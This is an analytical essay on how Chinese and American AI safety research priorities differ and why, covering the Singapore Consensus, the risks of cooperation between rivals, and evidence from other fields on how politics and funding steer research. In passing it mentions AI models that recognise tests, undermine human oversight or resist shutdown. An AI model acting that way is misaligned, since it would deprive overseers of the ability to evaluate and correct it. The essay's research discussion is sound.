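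Societal resilience means preparing people and institutions to cope when AI fails or someone misuses it. The 2025 edition covered it briefly as part of the work on control. The 2026 edition gives it equal rank because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also puts more weight on open-weight models and on models that recognise tests or undermine human oversight.

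The Chinese role grew as well. In 2026 one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, which also helped run the secretariat. The presence of four large companies is a change from 2025, when Chinese involvement came mainly from universities, state laboratories and Concordia AI. But DeepSeek is missing from both lists, and one employee's contribution does not commit a company to anything. The 2025 edition states that its contributors took part as individuals.

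The drafting process also limits what we can infer from the consensus. In 2025 the planning committee drafted the text from existing research agendas, most of them Western, and participants then commented on it over several rounds. The final version was meant to record points of broad agreement and excluded policy research, so the process favoured topics that nobody strongly opposed. The consensus is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can accept the same list of topics, but not that they would have written the same list separately or would rank the topics the same way.

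Researchers on both sides of the debate over open-weight models can support tests of retrained models while disagreeing about whether a bad result should stop a release. The 2026 edition calls for research on models that people could retrain for harm. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the steering committee, has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying challenged him directly in her article announcing CnAISDA. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

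### What rivals could work on together

Countries can agree on a research topic more easily than they can work on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where countries pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. By these definitions, the Singapore Consensus mostly promotes coordination, although writing it was a collaboration.

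Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways collaboration could backfire. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They then assessed four areas of technical work for these risks.

| Area | Example | A risk of working together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used for training | A hidden flaw could let one country fake compliance |
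| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries may promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety experiments | A partner could use it to build more powerful models |
| Evaluations | Testing models for hacking ability | The tests could expose weaknesses in a country's networks |

They concluded that verification and protocols may be suitable for rivals and pose fewer difficulties than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not call any area safe. Verification usually confirms a claim a developer has already made, and protocols contain what experts on all sides already know, so neither need reveal much. Even so, an inspector counting chips in a data centre might also learn about its security. Developing verification tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, could make it harder to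 plant a backdoor.

The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a Cold War rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and American officials could explain the devices without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the technology itself, since some also make models more useful.

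Evaluations are difficult for a related reason. Testers try to draw out a dangerous model's best performance to find out what it can do, and the same techniques could help a rival improve its own models. Tests for false or biased answers are less sensitive than tests for hacking or weapons. Shared concerns may therefore not lead to joint projects. Cyberattacks and biological weapons appear in both Chinese and American safety frameworks, but they are among the subjects the two governments would find hardest to test together.

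### How rivalry changes the reception

In January 2026 the WeChat account AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant" in its summary of *The Adolescence of Technology*. His September essay, which called for a slowdown and for chip controls on China, got a very different reception. He wrote that a slowdown would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would endanger the world.

According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" but also said that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the Anthropic CEO's essay a "Cold War playbook". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry denied it.

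Guo's reply is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about a slowdown, because the essay proposed one alongside a plan to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. A proposal without the chip controls would have been a better test of Chinese opinion.

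Rivalry also affected engineers. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a personal blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps going because he thinks other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He most fears a future in which a few technology companies control the most advanced AI. He wrote that Anthropic being in control would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

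Zhang condemns the comparison, as most readers outside China probably would. But Western safety writers also commonly worry about a race that nobody can leave and a small group with overwhelming power. Amodei, too, fears that AI will entrench an unaccountable power, in his case the Chinese Communist Party. He and Liu therefore share much of the diagnosis, but each sees the other's side as the danger. Their remedies also conflict. Liu wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, which would make a dangerous model much harder to contain.

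Online comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang concludes that the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to see it as driven by hostility to China. The evidence is mostly comments and media coverage, which attract people with strong feelings, and DeepSeek has not endorsed the post. Zhang is more persuasive about why these Chinese observers were surprised. At a conference in Seoul that summer, a Chinese attendee with years of experience around AI was baffled to hear that Amodei supported export controls because he sincerely believed in democracy. The edited Chinese versions of Amodei's January essay may have added to this surprise by including his fears about AI but leaving out his views on the Party.

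Hostile language can also drive away people who have already moved. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had called China a serious security threat. He still belonged to the American community under the employer rule, but Anthropic, which does a great deal of safety research, lost someone who could have explained its thinking to colleagues in China.

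### Shared research or shared vocabulary

Contact between countries has led to joint research as well as a shared vocabulary, but most of that research takes place at universities and does not clearly extend to the most capable models. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. It kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. These figures predate most of the research on today's language models. A joint paper on how image classifiers handle distorted pictures is real collaboration, but it is weak evidence of whether the same laboratories would jointly study a model that resists being shut down.

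Borrowed methods are more common in frontier work. Shanghai AI Lab uses testing software from the British institute, so researchers in Shanghai and London can run the same test and compare results without working together. Singer and colleagues see the 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies as a domestic version of the commitments developers made in Seoul. Borrowed ideas may last longer than a joint project because they do not depend on good relations between governments. But each country can also adapt them, and outsiders may not notice if the name stays the same.

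Smaller countries can sometimes cooperate on AI safety in ways that the United States and China cannot. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming AI systems. The American and Chinese governments had done far less together by early 2025. Their most notable agreement, in November 2024, was that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and each government can carry out that agreement without working with the other.

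Concordia AI's visit to the United States in autumn 2026 showed how much the American and Chinese research communities still do not know about each other. According to Maxwell, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. The answers depend on what governments and company leaders are willing to give up, so more joint papers would not provide them.

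## Whether nationality explains the differences

Researchers in different countries have different upbringings, governments, employers, funders and computers, so any of these could explain why Chinese and American papers differ. The best evidence on causes comes from other fields, where political pressure, money and access to tools have all affected what researchers studied. Far fewer studies have tested whether culture does too. Nobody appears to have tested any of these causes in AI safety research.

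### Five explanations

A cultural explanation is that researchers absorb values from the society they grew up in, such as a preference for harmony, and choose problems accordingly. A political one is that they study what their government rewards and avoid what it punishes, as when Chinese companies work on blocking forbidden content to get a chatbot approved. Funders and employers could also set the agenda, whatever the government wants. Access to the most capable models may matter too, because researchers cannot easily study dangerous behaviour in a model they cannot use. The agendas may also be more alike than they look, because some work is unpublished or available only in Chinese.

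| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural tradition | Researchers keep their priorities when they move abroad, and Singapore resembles mainland China | Priorities that change within a few years or soon after a move |
| Political incentives | Topics shift after a change of rules or officials, especially among people whose careers depend on the state | No shift after such a change |
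| Funding and employers | Researchers with similar employers and funders choose similar topics in both countries | A large gap between similarly funded universities |
| Distance from the most capable models | The gap is small for topics that need no advanced model, and shrinks as a country's models improve | A large gap on topics that anyone can study |
| Gaps in publication or translation | The gap shrinks when a count includes Chinese-language and unpublished work | The same gap in complete records of research |

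Distance from advanced models is a poor explanation for the shortage of Chinese-led papers on general fairness, because a researcher can study general fairness on a laptop with a table of loan decisions. The mix of companies and universities does not explain the shortage either. Politics, culture, university funding and missing Chinese-language papers all remain possible explanations.

TC260's treatment of loss of control changed greatly between 2024 and 2026, which counts against a purely cultural explanation because cultural traditions usually change over generations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Wasil and Durgin's collection of public statements in which leaders in both countries express concern about loss of control. It contrasts these statements with Siddiqui and colleagues' analysis of more than 40 policy documents, which found that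 American laboratories defined and tested for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. Similar concerns but different practices suggest that incentives or resources matter, although leaders' statements may not reflect what researchers believe.

The history of AI research also fits the distance explanation better than the idea of a fixed national style. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) examined 60 years of abstracts and found that China's choice of topics tended to lag behind America's between 2000 and 2010, then moved closer to America's. The study covers AI in general and predates today's chatbots, so safety research may have developed differently.

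Some causes work through others. American export controls, for example, are a political decision that affects Chinese research by limiting its computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia H800 chips, which complied with earlier American rules, and how Chinese developers turned to models that need less computing power. A shortage of chips could also discourage safety tests that need a lot of computing power, and the cause would then be American rather than Chinese policy.

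### Separating workplaces from choices

Suppose a larger share of safety papers from country A than from country B are about loss of control. Researchers in country A may be more interested in the subject, or more of them may work at companies and nonprofits, where it is popular. A method that demographers use to compare death rates can distinguish between these explanations.

The method needs two numbers for each sector in each country. The first, *w*, is the sector's share of the country's safety papers. The second, *p*, is the share of that sector's papers that are about loss of control. The gap between the countries is then the sum of two parts:

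- Workplace part: add up (wA − wB)(pA + pB)/2 over all sectors.
- Choice part: add up (pA − pB)(wA + wB)/2 over all sectors.

The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented figures | Companies and nonprofits | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's papers (wA) | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those on loss of control (pA) | 50% | 10% |
| Share of B's papers (wB) | 10% | 90% |
| Share of those on loss of control (pB) | 40% | 8% |

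In country A, 26% of all papers are about loss of control (40% of 50%, plus 60% of 10%). In country B the figure is 11.2%, so the gap is 14.8 percentage points.

For the workplace part, companies and nonprofits contribute 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points. Universities contribute −0.3 × 9 = −2.7 points, because a smaller share of A's papers comes from universities. The total is 10.8 points. For the choice part, companies and nonprofits contribute 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 points and universities contribute 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points, for a total of 4.0 points.

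Nearly three-quarters of the gap therefore comes from where people work. Within each type of workplace, A's researchers write about loss of control only a quarter more often than B's, though from the national totals alone they might appear more than twice as interested in it.

The formulas average the two countries' figures because the result would otherwise depend on which country is used as the standard. The workplace part would be 12.0 points with A's topic choices and 9.6 points with B's.

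The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the sectors. If nonprofits write mainly about loss of control and companies rarely do, grouping them together could make a difference in where researchers work look like a difference in what they choose to study. Joint papers also complicate the comparison, because Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Fractional counting would at least stop a joint paper from counting fully for both countries.

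Even a careful calculation would not show what causes the differences. Politics could explain part of the difference in where researchers work, because China's law on foreign NGOs makes independent research harder to fund. Limited access to advanced models, or papers missing from the data, could explain part of the difference in what researchers choose to study.

The American half of the calculation is more feasible. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. They had to collect Anthropic's papers from its website because OpenAlex, the research database they used, contained none. They also found some evidence that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work for competitive reasons. A Chinese count would need company websites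 and Chinese-language journals as well as the usual databases. Concordia AI's list of research groups does not give each sector's share of papers on each topic, so it cannot replace such a count.

### Department heads in China and Singapore

*Power and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2022) offers strong evidence that institutions can change what scholars study. It examines social science departments at 109 leading Chinese universities between 1990 and 2019. Department heads at these universities have considerable power over promotion, dismissal and resources. If professors adapt their research to please a new head, their papers should become more like the head's work after the appointment, but not before it.

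Professors' abstracts became about 7% more similar to the new head's almost immediately and stayed more similar for at least four years. New heads in the same discipline at other universities had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that professors were just following a fashion. Communist Party secretaries, who share power with the heads, had about three times as much influence. That estimate is imprecise because it covers only the secretaries who had published research.

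Acemoglu and colleagues then repeated the test in Singapore, which they describe as culturally similar to China but with universities modelled on British and American ones. They found no effect across 58 changes of leadership. If a cultural habit of deferring to superiors explained the Chinese result, a similar effect should have appeared there. But the comparison covers only 17 departments, and Singapore differs from mainland China in more than its universities.

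The shift may also be smaller than it sounds. For each year, Acemoglu and colleagues scored professors only on whichever of their papers most resembled any of the head's work. A professor who wrote one paper to please a new head and otherwise carried on as before could count as having changed direction.

Two findings suggest that the effect would be weaker in AI safety. Heads had the least influence in the highest-ranked departments, and universities such as Tsinghua and Peking do much of China's safety research. Heads also tended to have more influence in disciplines that suffered more persecution during the Cultural Revolution, mostly in the humanities and social sciences.

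The study's results were very similar for English-language papers alone, so these professors do not seem to have used foreign journals to pursue interests they hid at home. If the same is true in computer science, English papers are a reasonable guide to the direction of Chinese work, though they could still miss whole topics that researchers write about only in Chinese.

### Governments as censors, critics and customers

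Scholars of sensitive subjects may follow the state especially closely. Ma's *How Does an Authoritarian State Co-opt Its Social Scientists Studying Civil Society?* examined 14,088 researchers who published on Chinese civil society between 1998 and 2018. Those at the centre of the co-author network closely followed the language of the state's policy plans. Civil society is a much riskier subject in China than jailbreak resistance, but Kennedy's *Guiding science in China* (2025) reports that officials have recently increased efforts to steer science in general towards national priorities.

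Political incentives can also lead Chinese researchers to study extreme risks. Now that TC260 warns about loss of control, an ambitious professor has a reason to work on it. The same incentives that once favoured work on forbidden content could therefore make the Chinese agenda more like the American one.

Governments can also encourage a line of research by buying its products. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on Chinese AI firms, government contracts and local unrest. It found that unrest led authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that the firms with contracts then innovated more for both commercial customers and the state. Government demand for content filters or agent tests could have a similar effect on safety research.

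American politics redirects researchers too. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists in the United States after tensions with China rose and the Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against suspected economic espionage. It compared 6,926 who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with people from other countries.

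After 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. They also changed topics more, often before receiving any new grant, so the requirements of new grants cannot fully explain the changes. Changing topic reduced the loss of funding in less sensitive fields, but not in sensitive ones such as electronics and digital hardware.

These findings complicate the idea that nationality is a set of values. Changing topics did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent financially. Those without Chinese co-authors changed topics about as much as those with them, perhaps because both groups expected closer scrutiny. A researcher's origins can therefore affect their choice of topic through other people's suspicion, even if the researcher shares the values of everyone else in the laboratory.

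The study covers science and engineering generally, and its measure might miss changes of topic within AI safety. Li and colleagues used the journals a scientist cited to detect a move to a new topic. A computer scientist who switched from studying deception to studying jailbreaks might keep citing the same conferences.

### Funding limits and stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. The policy is a useful test of how much a funder can change research, because scientists had not chosen it and it affected one narrow field.

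*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) traced later work through citations to the field's founding papers and compared it with work on RNA interference, a genetics breakthrough of the same period that the policy did not affect. American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% short of the expected level, mainly between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners then led a recovery.

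*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same share as for RNA interference. Like the other study, it found a slow start in the early 2000s, so the two disagree less than they seem to. State governments then helped fill the gap, providing $250 million in 2007.

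A funding restriction affects AI safety research most when researchers have no other source of funding. An American who loses a federal grant might get money from a foundation or a company. A Chinese researcher has fewer alternatives, so the effects of a similar loss would probably last longer.

Stem cell research also shows why laws and culture are hard to separate. Vakili and colleagues grouped together countries such as Germany and Japan, where laws or cultural norms constrained work on embryos. These countries were strong in other stem cell research, contributing to 28% of papers, but they contributed to only 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells. Laws about embryos often reflect moral beliefs, however, so the comparison cannot show how scientists with the same beliefs would have behaved without the laws.

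Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that getting established scientists to change topic even slightly required a substantial amount of money. Funders may therefore influence a country's agenda more through the people they bring into a field than through those already working in it. The Chinese university study also suggests this, since newly hired professors moved closer to their heads' interests than existing staff did.

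### Access to mice and models

Access to certain genetically engineered mice in medical research is a rough parallel for access to advanced AI. Academics had needed costly licences to use the mice and had to report every year to the chemical company DuPont, according to the American Economic Association. After the National Institutes of Health reached agreements in the late 1990s, they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee instead.

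Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, found that easier access to genetically engineered mice attracted new researchers and led to more varied lines of research. If access to AI models has a similar effect, scientists without the best models should concentrate on fewer problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models and suits academic publishing. Limited access to the best models should therefore produce only a small gap between China and the United States in interpretability, and a larger one in tests of what the most capable models can do.

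However, a researcher's distance from the frontier doesn't depend only on nationality. Professors at Stanford and Tsinghua can both download the weights of DeepSeek's best model, but neither can inspect those of Anthropic's. The explanation probably works best for differences between the two countries' companies, which can study the internals of their own models.

### Researchers who move and companies in two countries

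Researchers who move to another country keep the same upbringing but work in new surroundings, so following them could help separate the two influences. If someone from Wuhan adopts the topics of new colleagues in Berkeley, institutions probably matter. If they keep their old topics, early training or culture may matter more.

The data for such a test exist. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) tracked scholars who moved abroad once and had careers of at least five years both before and after the move. Their collaboration with the country they had left fell sharply compared with that of similar scholars who stayed. The study did not examine their research topics.

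Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, measured changes of research direction. They compared 1,563 young scientists whom a Chinese government programme had recruited from abroad with others who had moved without the programme's support or had not moved. They studied career success and did not test whether the newcomers' topics came to resemble those of their Chinese colleagues. Larger changes of direction were associated with fewer citations later. Scientists therefore have a career reason to keep their old topics after moving, so doing so would not by itself prove that culture influences their choice of topic.

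People also choose where to move. A student who already worries about loss of control may go to Berkeley for that reason, so a good study would also compare research topics from well before the move. The small sample is another problem, because few of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had moved back to China, and most of those probably did not work on safety.

Changes of employer are easier to study. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) covered 60,701 AI researchers, of whom about 8%, or nearly 5,000, had moved from universities to companies. That is enough people to compare the topics they worked on before and after the move. But a change of topic would not prove that the employer caused it, because companies may hire people who already planned to switch topics.

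Another approach is to compare one company's laboratories in two countries. Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research Asia, since 1998. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of leading conferences, found that it and Alibaba wrote more papers with universities than any other companies. There should therefore be enough published work to compare with that of Microsoft's American laboratories. If the safety papers from both countries covered similar topics, the employer would seem to matter more than the country.

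Papers written with universities would need to be analyzed separately, because a Chinese professor may have chosen the topic. The comparison would hold the employer fixed but could not separate culture from politics, because the Beijing laboratory must follow Chinese law and American export rules. Nobody appears to have sorted the two sets of safety papers by topic.
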